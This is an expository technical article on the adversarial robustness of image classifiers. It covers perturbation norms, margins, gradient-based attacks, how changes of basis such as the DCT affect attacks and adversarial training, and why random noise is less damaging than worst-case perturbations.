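# Adversarial Robustness of Classifiers Along Different Input Directions

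## Perturbations, directions and distance to the decision boundary

Adversarial robustness is a trained classifier's ability to keep sorting inputs into the right classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for photographs, when someone alters the inputs slightly to make it fail. Many accurate image classifiers change their answer after an alteration too small for a person to notice, yet they often tolerate much larger alterations in other directions. A direction is a way of changing the image, such as brightening every pixel equally, or brightening one pixel while darkening its neighbour. The amount of change a classifier tolerates can differ greatly between directions. Nearly all the evidence on this subject comes from image classifiers.

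### Scores, boundaries and norms

A classifier receives an image as a vector x of d numbers, one per pixel (three per pixel in colour), usually scaled to between 0 and 1. This vector is a point in d-dimensional space. The classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. With only two classes, a single score f(x) is enough. It is positive for one class and negative for the other, and the boundary is where f(x) = 0.

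A perturbation is a change δ added to x. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly on purpose so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. "Slightly" needs a measure of size, and researchers mostly use three:

- The ℓ1 norm, ‖δ‖₁, adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates.
- The ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is ordinary length: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single coordinate.

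The ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms can give very different sizes for the same perturbation. A change of 0.01 to each of 10,000 pixels has size 0.01 in ℓ∞, 1 in ℓ2 and 100 in ℓ1. A change of 0.4 to a single pixel has size 0.4 in all three.

The budget ε is the largest perturbation allowed, measured in a stated norm. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which allows each pixel value to change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. This is the most common budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

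The margin of an input is its distance to the decision boundary, in ℓ2 unless stated otherwise. (In texts on support vector machines, the word means the smallest such distance over the whole training set.) To compare directions, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, restrict the search for perturbations to a subspace, meaning all the combinations of some chosen directions. The subspace margin is the length of the shortest perturbation within that subspace that changes the classifier's answer. It is never smaller than the full margin, because the unrestricted search also covers every perturbation in the subspace.

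### Distances for a linear classifier

These distances have exact formulas for a linear classifier. Its score is f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel, b is a constant, and w·x is the sum of the pixel values, each multiplied by its weight.

Moving the input x a distance t along a vector v of ℓ2 length 1 changes the score from f(x) to f(x) + t(w·v), which is zero at t = −f(x)/(w·v). The distance to the boundary along v, allowing movement in either direction, is therefore |f(x)|/|w·v|. If w·v = 0, the score never changes, so moving along v never reaches the boundary.

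The shortest path to the decision boundary follows the unit direction v with the largest |w·v|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·v| is at most ‖w‖₂, with equality only when v points along w or directly against it. The ℓ2 margin is therefore |f(x)|/‖w‖₂, and the perturbation −f(x)w/‖w‖₂² achieves it.

Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, each coordinate can move by up to ε independently, so the most damaging perturbation moves every coordinate by the full ε in the direction that pushes the score toward the decision boundary. This changes the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or ε‖w‖₁, so the smallest sufficient budget is |f(x)|/‖w‖₁. Under an ℓ1 budget, the most damaging perturbation changes only the pixel with the largest absolute weight, and the distance is |f(x)| divided by that absolute weight.

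For example, suppose a toy classifier with four pixels has the score w·x minus a constant, with w = (1, 1, 1, 1), and an input scores 0.4. Since ‖w‖₂ = 2 and ‖w‖₁ = 4, the input's ℓ2 margin is 0.4/2 = 0.2 and its ℓ∞ margin is 0.4/4 = 0.1. Darkening every pixel by 0.1 achieves both minimum distances, and any other perturbation that reaches the boundary is larger in both norms.

| Direction of change | Unit vector v | \|w·v\| | ℓ2 distance to the boundary |
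|---|---|---|---|
| All four pixels together | (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| First two pixels together | (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 | 1.41 | 0.28 |
| First pixel alone | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.4 |
| First pixel up, second down | (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 | 0 | none |

The second distance is also the subspace margin for all changes confined to the first two pixels. An input could move any distance in the last direction without changing class. Three independent directions have this property, because the directions orthogonal to w span three of the four dimensions. Rotating the coordinates would not change the ℓ2 distances, but it might change the ℓ∞ margin.

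A classifier can be perfectly accurate and still have a small margin. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, give a toy example similar to this one. Each image has four pixels and contains either a vertical or a horizontal line, with 0.05 added to every pixel for vertical lines and subtracted for horizontal ones. A linear classifier that sums the pixels labels every image correctly, but it uses only this faint difference in brightness, and its margin is 0.1. A quadratic classifier that multiplies pairs of pixels and responds to the line's orientation is just as accurate and has a margin of about 0.71.

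### The input gradient

Close to any one input, a linear function usually approximates a neural network. The input gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of rates at which the score changes with each input coordinate, and for a small perturbation δ, f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ. The gradient thus takes the place of w, and |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖₂ estimates the margin. With more than two classes, the same reasoning applies to the difference between the current class's score and each other class's score.

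The estimate can fail away from x. Suppose the four-pixel score had an extra term, −(x₁ − x₂)², and the first two pixels of the input were equal. The gradient at that input would still be (1, 1, 1, 1), so the slope in the direction "first pixel up, second down" would still be zero. A zero slope rules out only a first-order effect. Moving a length t in that direction would lower the score by 2t², so a boundary would appear at t ≈ 0.45.

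### Three ways of searching

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, applies the ℓ∞ calculation to a network. It works with the loss L, the number that training tries to reduce and that grows as the classifier gives the correct class less probability. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each coordinate, multiplies by ε and adds the result to the image:

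δ = ε sign(∇L(x)).

The method requires one gradient computation. Its result is exact for a linear classifier with two classes. On the four-pixel input, a budget of 0.09 leaves the score at 0.04 and the predicted class unchanged, while a budget of 0.11 brings the score to −0.04 and changes the class. On a network, the method uses the slope at the starting point for the whole step to the edge of the budget, even if the slope changes along the way.

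Smaller steps repair some of that. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the sign step with a small step size, recomputed the gradient each time, and clipped every pixel back to within ε of its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied this procedure under its general name, projected gradient descent (PGD), with random starting points. It runs as follows:

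1. Start at a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Take a step of size α along the sign of that gradient.
4. If the result lies outside the allowed set, return it to the nearest point inside. For an ℓ∞ budget this means clipping each coordinate.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, then perhaps begin again from another random point.

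PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the attack 100,000 times around individual images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were nearly equal. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. PGD remains the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

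DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, has no budget. It looks for the nearest boundary by treating the network as linear, jumping to where the boundary would then be, and correcting:

1. At the current point, compute for every rival class the gap between its score and the original class's score, and the gradient of that gap.
2. Divide the size of each gap by the ℓ2 length of its gradient. This is the linear margin formula, applied once per rival.
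3. Pick the rival with the smallest result and move straight to its estimated boundary.
4. If the class has not changed, repeat from the new point.
5. Add up all the moves and lengthen the total by 2 percent, so that the input crosses the boundary instead of stopping on it.

On the four-pixel classifier, one step is enough to cross the decision boundary. The step darkens each pixel by 0.1, and overshooting by 2 percent takes the score to −0.008. An ℓ∞ version instead divides the score by the ℓ1 norm of the gradient and moves along the gradient's sign.

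The fast gradient sign method and PGD test whether a perturbation within a fixed budget can fool the classifier. Results over a test set are reported as the fool ratio, which is the share of inputs whose predicted class changes, or the robust accuracy, which is the share the classifier still gets right. DeepFool instead estimates the margin, which is each input's distance to the decision boundary. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues needed margins in many different subspaces, so they judged PGD unsuitable and restricted DeepFool's perturbations to each subspace in turn. Running PGD at a series of shrinking budgets can still give a rough estimate of the margin.

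Both kinds of measurement can overestimate robustness. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that finding the exact margin of a deep network is intractable. DeepFool chooses each step greedily and may miss a smaller perturbation that crosses the boundary, so the length of the one it finds is only an upper bound on the margin. Likewise, Salvatore and colleagues point out that the accuracy left after an attack is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may succeed on more inputs. Lower bounds require certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation in a stated region changes the classifier's answer.

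The choice of method can change the measured margin considerably. On the image classifier GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19 percent of the image's ℓ2 norm, against 4.7 percent for the fast gradient sign method. The comparison somewhat favors DeepFool, because the sign method is designed to produce a small ℓ∞ norm, not a small ℓ2 norm, and it had to use the same perturbation size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90 percent of them.

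### The linearity hypothesis

Attacks on classifiers predate deep learning. By 2004, spammers were getting past linear spam filters by adding innocent words to their messages. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues started the present field with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used a general-purpose optimisation routine to search for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label, and found one that was hard to see for every network and image they tried. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, perturbations averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of about 1 per pixel made the digits almost unreadable, but the classifier still got half of them right. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in improbable "pockets", scattered so densely that there is one near almost every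 image.

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite explanation, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Linearity is enough because an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can shift the score of a linear classifier by up to εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute value of the weights. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Extending the toy classifier from four pixels to 10,000, while keeping every weight at 1 and the score at 0.4, reduces its ℓ∞ margin from 0.1 to 0.00004.

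Their main evidence was the success of the crude one-step attack, which raised one network's error rate on MNIST to 89.4 percent with a budget of 0.25. When they moved a digit along the attack direction, the class scores changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range, which is inconsistent with adversarial examples lying in isolated pockets. They concluded that "the direction of perturbation, rather than the specific point in space, matters most". If networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, this would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another.

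Later theory supports part of this, but only for networks with random rather than trained weights. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) considers two-layer networks and inputs of length √d. With high probability, the score and the length of the gradient are both around 1, and the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d. A single gradient step of roughly constant length therefore flips the sign of the score, and the step's length relative to the input shrinks as 1/√d. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a gradient-step attack also succeeds on random networks with more layers.

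Measurements on trained networks give the linearity hypothesis less support. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its fast-gradient-sign version usually lie in different regions, and that the attack direction crosses more regions than a random direction does. The paper treats this as a refutation, which seems too strong, because a function can cross many regions and stay nearly straight if its slope changes little at each crossing, as it does in the random networks that Bubeck and colleagues analysed. A finding by Mądry and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Some of the perturbations that PGD found pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, and the agreement with that gradient weakened as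 the perturbations grew. Linearity explains well why a single gradient step so often succeeds, but it does not explain every adversarial example within a realistic perturbation budget.

Researchers have not settled on a replacement. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that networks pack more features into their internal representations than the representations have dimensions, so the features interfere with one another and an attacker can exploit the overlap. In toy models, changing either the amount of packing or the robustness changed the other. In a full-sized image network, they tested only whether changing robustness changed the packing. Salvatore and colleagues instead argue that the set of images a network confidently assigns to a class extends in so many directions that almost any image lies close to it.

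## What a change of basis alters and what it leaves alone

Pixel values are one way of writing an image as numbers. JPEG compression uses another, the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes small blocks of an image as sums of waves. Each uses a different basis, which is a set of directions that can be combined to build any input. An input's coordinates are the amounts of each direction it contains. Only some properties of a classifier depend on the choice of basis.

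### Rotations preserve ℓ2 distances

A basis is orthonormal if its directions all have ℓ2 length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. Changing from pixels to such a basis means multiplying x by a matrix Q, where QᵀQ is the identity, to get new coordinates u = Qx. This is a rotation, sometimes combined with a reflection. Since Qᵀu = x, the function g(u) = f(Qᵀu) gives every image the same score as f does, so the classifier has not changed.

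A perturbation δ becomes Qδ, and its ℓ2 length stays the same:

‖Qδ‖₂² = δᵀQᵀQδ = δᵀδ = ‖δ‖₂².

The ℓ2 ball around an image therefore contains the same images in both bases. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues prove in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (2020) that the ℓ2 margin is also the same. Any perturbation that changes the class in one basis corresponds to a perturbation of equal length that changes it in the other, so the margin cannot be smaller in either basis.

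A change of basis can simplify calculations. Fawzi and colleagues used one to find the margin of their quadratic classifier for lines in four-pixel images. In a suitable orthonormal basis, the classifier's score is u₁² − u₄², and one of the images has u₁ = 1 and u₄ = 0. The nearest point with a score of zero is u₁ = u₄ = 1/2, at a distance of 1/√2. In the original pixel basis, moving to that point shifts half of one line pixel's brightness to a pixel outside the line.

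An ℓ∞ budget depends on the basis. It allows a cube of perturbations with edges parallel to the coordinate axes, so rotating the basis rotates the cube. The cube's volume and the largest ℓ2 norm it allows, ε√d, stay the same, but its corners point in different directions. An ℓ1 budget allows a diamond with its corners on the axes, and the diamond rotates with the basis too.

### The four-pixel classifier in the Hadamard basis

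The Hadamard basis for four pixels consists of these directions:

(1, 1, 1, 1)/2, (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 and (1, −1, −1, 1)/2.

The first brightens all the pixels together, and each of the others brightens two and darkens two. The toy classifier's weights, w = (1, 1, 1, 1), become (2, 0, 0, 0) in this basis. For the input with a score of 0.4, the margins are as follows:

| | Pixel basis | Hadamard basis |
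|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| ℓ2 margin | 0.4/2 = 0.2 | 0.4/2 = 0.2 |
| ℓ∞ margin | 0.4/4 = 0.1 | 0.4/2 = 0.2 |
| ℓ1 margin | 0.4/1 = 0.4 | 0.4/2 = 0.2 |
| Axes that never reach the boundary | 0 | 3 |

Darkening every pixel by 0.1 just reaches the boundary. In Hadamard coordinates, this perturbation is (−0.2, 0, 0, 0), which exceeds a Hadamard ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. Lowering all four Hadamard coordinates by 0.1 is within that budget, but it darkens the first pixel by 0.2 and leaves the others unchanged, which exceeds a pixel ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. It lowers the score only to 0.2, short of the boundary.

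The change of basis has not made the classifier more robust. The three harmless directions exist whichever basis is used, and the Hadamard basis happens to have axes along them. For a classifier that depends only on the first pixel, with weight 2, the two columns would swap.

*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) builds on a rule from robust optimisation that covers all these cases. For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary in any norm is |f(x)| divided by the dual norm of w, which is the largest value of w·δ over perturbations δ of size 1. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, so if the ℓ∞ budget applies to the rotated coordinates Qδ, the distance is |f(x)|/‖Qw‖₁.

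The effect of the basis on an ℓ∞ margin is thus its effect on the ℓ1 norm of the weights. For a vector of fixed ℓ2 length in d dimensions,

‖w‖₂ ≤ ‖w‖₁ ≤ √d ‖w‖₂.

The lower limit applies when only one coordinate is nonzero, and the upper limit when all coordinates have the same absolute value. Depending on the basis, a linear classifier's ℓ∞ margin can therefore range from 1/√d of its ℓ2 margin to the full ℓ2 margin. With four pixels, the factor √d is 2, as in the table. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so the factor is about 55.

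### The gradient in new coordinates

Attacks on neural networks need the input gradient in whichever basis they use. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo showed how to get it from the pixel gradient, with what they call the "basis trick", in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023). The proof is short:

1. Let A be the matrix that turns the new coordinates u back into pixels, so that x = Au.
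2. A small change h in u changes the pixels by Ah, and the score by about ∇f(x)·(Ah).
3. This equals (A\*∇f(x))·h, where A\* is the adjoint of A: its transpose, with complex conjugates if the entries are complex.
4. The gradient with respect to u is the vector whose dot product with h gives the change in score, so it is A\*∇f(x).
5. If A is unitary, which is the complex counterpart of orthogonal, then A\* = A⁻¹. But A⁻¹ is the transform from pixels to the new coordinates, so transforming the pixel gradient gives the gradient in the new coordinates.

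The result applies to the Fourier transform, the DCT and orthonormal wavelets. Krishnamachari and colleagues measure how sensitive a network is to each spatial frequency using only one ordinary gradient computation and one transform.

Only the last step requires a unitary transform. If the transform is not unitary, its adjoint and inverse differ, and using the inverse gives the wrong gradient. Suppose the new first coordinate of the four-pixel input is twice the first pixel, and the others are unchanged. The correct gradient is (0.5, 1, 1, 1), because a change of one unit in the new coordinate changes the pixel by only half a unit. Transforming the pixel gradient would give (2, 1, 1, 1), which makes the least sensitive coordinate look like the most sensitive. The ℓ2 margin also changes, from 0.2 to 0.22. A common version of the Fourier transform omits the normalising factor. Transforming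 the pixel gradient with it gives a result that is d times too large at every frequency, so comparisons between frequencies still hold.

An attack that uses the gradient can still depend on the basis. An ℓ2 attack moves along the gradient itself, which is the same step in every orthonormal basis, but an ℓ∞ attack moves along the signs of the gradient's coordinates, and taking signs does not commute with a rotation. For example, a gradient with Hadamard coordinates (1, 1, 1, 0) is (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5) in pixels. Its pixel signs are (1, 1, 1, −1), and in Hadamard coordinates that step is also (1, 1, 1, −1). The fourth pattern was absent from the gradient but is as large as the other three in the perturbation. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports the same effect when an attacker tries to use only chosen DCT waves. The ℓ2 perturbations stay within the chosen set,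 while the sign operation makes the ℓ∞ perturbations spread into higher frequencies.

### Adversarial training in one basis

If the allowed cubes differ so much, training against one might not protect against another. Awasthi, Yu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Adversarial Robustness Across Representation Spaces*, using CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50, a standard image network. They trained two networks adversarially, meaning on inputs perturbed to raise the loss. One was trained against ℓ∞ attacks on pixels and the other against ℓ∞ attacks on DCT coordinates, with a budget of 0.06 in both bases.

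To attack in the DCT basis, they placed two fixed linear layers in front of the network, a DCT and then an inverse DCT. Without an attack the two layers cancel and the network's output is unchanged. The attacker perturbs the coordinates between them:

1. Compute the image's DCT coordinates.
2. Pass them through the inverse DCT and the network, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the coordinates.
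3. Take a PGD step in those coordinates, keeping each within 0.06 of its original value, and repeat.
4. Turn the result back into pixels and clip the values to between 0 and 1.

The network trained on pixel attacks classified 44.02 percent of images correctly under pixel attacks, but 27.30 percent under DCT attacks. The network trained in the DCT basis scored 51.92 percent under DCT attacks and 11.80 percent under pixel attacks. Their accuracies on unperturbed images were 80.24 and 74.92 percent, respectively.

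The shapes of the two cubes suggest why protection carried over so poorly. Brightening every pixel of a 32-by-32 colour channel by 0.06 is within the pixel budget, but in an orthonormal DCT it changes a single coordinate by 0.06 × 32 = 1.92, which is 32 times the DCT budget. The network trained in the DCT basis was never trained on a change that large in any coordinate. Conversely, small changes to many DCT coordinates can add up at one pixel and change it by far more than 0.06.

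These scores come from a PGD attack with 40 steps and no restarts, but Awasthi and colleagues reached the same qualitative conclusions with 20 restarts.

### Adversarial training in several bases

Awasthi and colleagues then trained one network against six attacks at once, using ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets in both bases. Their aim was to make the loss under the worst of the six as small as possible. The method, multiplicative weights, gives each attack an importance and raises it fastest for the attacks that the network handles worst:

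1. Start every attack with an importance of 1.
2. For each batch of training images, draw one attack at random, with probability proportional to its importance. Run it on the batch and train the network on the perturbed images.
3. After every five passes through the training data, measure the network's loss L under each attack on held-out images. Multiply that attack's importance by e^(ηL), where η is a fixed positive number.
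4. Continue for 200 passes, then average the network's parameters over the last three rounds.

A theorem supports an idealised version of this procedure. Suppose there are k attacks, no loss exceeds R, and each round solves its weighted training problem to within an error a. After a number of rounds proportional to R² log k/b², a network drawn at random from all the rounds has an expected loss under the worst attack at most a + b above the best achievable. The practical version loses this guarantee because it averages parameters instead of keeping all the networks, and a deep network's loss is not convex. On CIFAR-10, averaging the parameters and averaging the outputs of the last three networks gave accuracies within two percentage points of each other.

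The comparison methods were round robin, which takes the attacks in a fixed order, and a greedy method, which always trains on the attack with the highest current loss. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent. In the "any of six" column, an image counts as correct only if all six attacks fail on it.

| Training | Pixel ℓ∞ | DCT ℓ∞ | Worst of six | Any of six | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
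| Pixel ℓ∞ only | 44.02 | 27.30 | – | – | 80.24 |
| DCT ℓ∞ only | 11.80 | 51.92 | – | – | 74.92 |
| Round robin | 29.99 | 45.63 | 29.99 | 29.70 | 81.80 |
| Greedy | 36.03 | 44.72 | 34.62 | 31.95 | 78.56 |
| Multiplicative weights | 39.13 | 42.27 | 39.13 | 36.18 | 80.66 |

Training against both attacks lowered accuracy by about 5 points under pixel attacks and 10 under DCT attacks, compared with networks trained against only that attack, but the network was no longer nearly defenceless in either basis. Training took 9.5 hours, not much longer than the 7.7 for pixel attacks alone, because each batch still faced only one attack. The advantage of multiplicative weights over the greedy method is less certain on CIFAR-10, since the greedy method's worst-attack score varied by 5.6 points in either direction. The advantage was much larger on MNIST, where multiplicative weights scored 57.57 percent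 under the worst attack, compared with 22.13 for the greedy method and 9.76 for round robin.

A change of basis should not affect the ℓ2 results, so they can be used to check the attacks. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with multiplicative weights scored 71.27 percent under pixel ℓ2 attacks and 71.24 percent under DCT ℓ2 attacks, as expected. On MNIST, the scores were 71.77 and 84.46 percent. The change of basis cannot cause that gap, so the DCT attack must have missed perturbations that the pixel attack found. This may be because pixel values are clipped and most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1.

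### Later tests

Later work has also found that robustness in pixels does not guarantee robustness in other coordinates, although its budgets are often hard to compare. Faghri and colleagues attacked leading CIFAR-10 defences from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, with an ℓ∞ budget on Fourier coordinates. Fourier coordinates are complex numbers, so the attack uses the gradient's phase instead of its sign and gives every coordinate of the perturbation the size ε. At a budget of 20/255, all the models had almost zero accuracy, but this is two and a half times the usual pixel budget, so the change of basis may not be the only cause. Models trained only to withstand ordinary image corruptions tolerated about as large a Fourier budget as the adversarially trained ones, which is stronger evidence that pixel robustness does not carry over.

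*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain* (Liao, Yeh and colleagues, 2024) used the same ℓ∞ budget, 0.003, in pixels and in the DCT coordinates of 8-by-8 blocks. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, four ordinary networks kept 45 to 60 percent accuracy under the pixel attack and at most 0.6 percent under the DCT attack. But the DCT budget allowed pixel changes of up to 0.122. With the orthonormal transform in the paper's formula, the limit would be √64 × 0.003 = 0.024, which suggests that the experiment used rescaled coordinates. Much of the difference in accuracy may therefore come from the larger perturbation rather than the change of basis.

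In the newest test, *Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) describes perturbations with a Gabor frame instead of an orthonormal basis. A Gabor frame is a set of small wave patches at different positions and frequencies. It has more patches than the image has pixels, so the patches overlap and cannot all be orthogonal to one another. A weighted ℓ2 budget on the frame coordinates becomes δᵀMδ ≤ ε² in pixels, where the matrix M depends on the frame. The allowed perturbations form an ellipsoid that is longer in some directions than in others.

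On the network used to build the perturbation, the attack succeeded about as often as AutoAttack, a standard combination of pixel attacks, but it succeeded more often when Kouni and colleagues transferred the perturbations to other networks. On RobustBench models for ImageNet, its average success rate was 63.4 percent, compared with 30.9 percent for AutoAttack and 32.1 percent for a Fourier attack. On those for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, the averages were 85.1, 44.4 and 46.0 percent, respectively.

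They matched the attacks by giving the ellipsoid the same volume as the ℓ∞ cube, which is a loose match in high dimensions. A CIFAR-100 image has 3,072 coordinates, so an ellipsoid can become ten times longer in ten directions and keep its volume by shrinking less than 1 percent in each of the others. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the ellipsoid allowing larger perturbations in a few sensitive directions.

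A defender cannot prepare for every basis, and *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that adversarial training generalises poorly to unseen attacks. The paper examines a different defence, a generative model intended to remove the perturbation before the classifier receives the image.

### Whether a small change is hard to see

A perturbation that is small in one basis can be easy to see, even if it stays within an ℓ∞ budget meant to keep it inconspicuous. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues added random perturbations to CIFAR-10 images using different numbers of DCT waves. They scaled the perturbations so that no pixel changed by more than 0.09 and the ℓ2 length stayed roughly constant. A single strong wave was plainly visible, but spreading the same amount of change over many waves made it much harder to notice. They concluded that an inconspicuous perturbation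 should be small in the DCT basis, and perhaps in the pixel basis too.

A perturbation that is small in the DCT basis is not reliably imperceptible either. Awasthi, Yu and colleagues show DCT attacks that they judge imperceptible, even though some pixels change by far more than 0.03, the usual limit for CIFAR-10. But Liao and colleagues found that their DCT attacks left visible periodic patterns. The attacks differed in size and scaling, and both groups judged visibility from example images, not from experiments with viewers.

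The right measure also depends on the images. Fawzi and colleagues give the example of pale grey drawings of a basketball and a football that differ by at most 0.11 at any pixel. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.11 is large enough to turn one drawing into the other, while an ℓ2 ball of the same volume is not. For handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, they consider ℓ∞ the better choice. Kouni and colleagues instead compared their example images using a structural similarity score, which reflects local patterns as well as pixel differences, and their attack scored better than both rivals. Faghri and colleagues cite earlier studies showing that even this score is an imperfect substitute for human vision.

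## Random directions compared with worst-case directions

The attacks described so far use perturbations chosen to cause misclassification. Random noise usually causes far fewer errors, even when it is much larger, as Szegedy and colleagues found with handwritten digits. This gap appears even in a linear classifier, and much of it comes from the geometry of high-dimensional space.

### One random direction

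For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary along a unit vector v is |f(x)|/|w·v|. Since w·v = ‖w‖₂ cos θ, where θ is the angle between v and w, this distance is the ℓ2 margin divided by |cos θ|. The typical size of cos θ for a random direction follows from symmetry:

1. Rotate the coordinates so that w points along the first axis. This changes no lengths or angles, and a random direction is still random afterwards.
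2. Now cos θ is simply the first coordinate of v.
3. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate differs from the others on average, so each square averages 1/d.
4. The typical (root-mean-square) size of cos θ is therefore 1/√d.

The boundary is thus about √d times farther away in a random direction than at its nearest point. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, has d = 150,528 coordinates, so the factor is about 388. The distance varies a lot between directions. In high dimensions cos θ is almost normally distributed, so the median distance is about 575 times the margin, and one direction in twenty reaches the boundary within 198 times the margin.

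Random noise usually moves a classifier's score less than a worst-case change of the same size because it raises the score through some pixels and lowers it through others, and these effects mostly cancel. Suppose a linear classifier takes 10,000 pixels as input, every weight is 1, and every pixel changes by 0.01. The score moves by 100 if all the changes have the same sign, but typically by about 1 if the signs are random.

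With four pixels, √d is 2, and the toy classifier's boundary typically lies about 0.4 away in a random direction, twice its margin of 0.2. If the classifier is extended to 150,528 pixels, with every weight still 1 and the score still 0.4, the margin falls to about 0.001, but the typical distance in a random direction stays at 0.4. Testing with random noise would hardly distinguish the two classifiers, although the larger one's margin is nearly 200 times smaller.

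The factor √d is only a ratio, and it also applies to a classifier with a comfortable margin. Whether margins shrink as images grow is an empirical question. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that adversarial examples become consistently easier to make as image resolution rises, but leaves open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the networks.

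### Random subspaces

An attacker who can combine several random directions needs a much smaller perturbation than one limited to a single random direction. Within a subspace S, the best direction is the projection P_S w of w onto S, and the subspace margin is |f(x)|/‖P_S w‖₂. By the same symmetry as before, projecting w onto a random m-dimensional subspace is like keeping m of the d coordinates of a random vector. The squares of those m coordinates add up to m/d of the vector's squared length on average, so ‖P_S w‖₂ is about √(m/d) ‖w‖₂, and the subspace margin is about √(d/m) times the full margin.

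| Random directions available (d = 150,528) | Approximate distance to the boundary, in margins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 388 |
| 10 | 123 |
| 1,505 (1 percent) | 10 |
| 37,632 (25 percent) | 2 |
| All | 1 |

The estimate also becomes more reliable as m grows. With 1,505 directions, the distance typically varies by about 2 percent from one random subspace to another.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, made this precise. Let r be the margin, r_S the subspace margin and τ a small number. For a linear classifier with L classes, with probability at least 1 − 2(L + 1)τ,

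√ζ₁ √(d/m) r ≤ r_S ≤ √ζ₂ √(d/m) r.

The factors ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and τ but not on d:

- ζ₁ = 1/(1 + 2√(ln(1/τ)/m) + 2 ln(1/τ)/m)
- ζ₂ = 1/max(τ^(2/m)/e, 1 − √(2(1 − τ^(2/m))))

For τ = 0.05, both lie between 0.8 and 1.3 once m reaches 250. The theorem is much looser for a single direction, placing the boundary between 0.31√d and 33√d margins away.

### Curved boundaries

A neural network's decision boundary is not flat, so Fawzi and colleagues extended the theorem to curved ones. They define curvature by fitting balls against the boundary. At each boundary point, take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies entirely on one side, and use whichever side has less room. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary, so a flat boundary has κ = 0. The theorem requires

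κr ≤ 0.2m/(ζ₂d).

A rough calculation explains this condition. To cross a flat boundary within S, the input has to move about r√(d/m), mostly parallel to the boundary. Over a distance s, a boundary with curvature κ can bend by about κs²/2, which here is κr²d/(2m). This is small compared with r only if κrd/m is small.

If the boundaries with all nearby rival classes meet the condition, the subspace margin is between 0.875√ζ₁ and 1.45√ζ₂ times √(d/m) r, with probability at least 1 − 4(L + 2)τ. The condition is strict. For a random 1 percent of dimensions, every fitted ball must have a radius at least 500 times the margin. For a single random direction in 150,528 dimensions, the radius must exceed 750,000 times the margin, even before allowing for ζ₂, which is large when m = 1.

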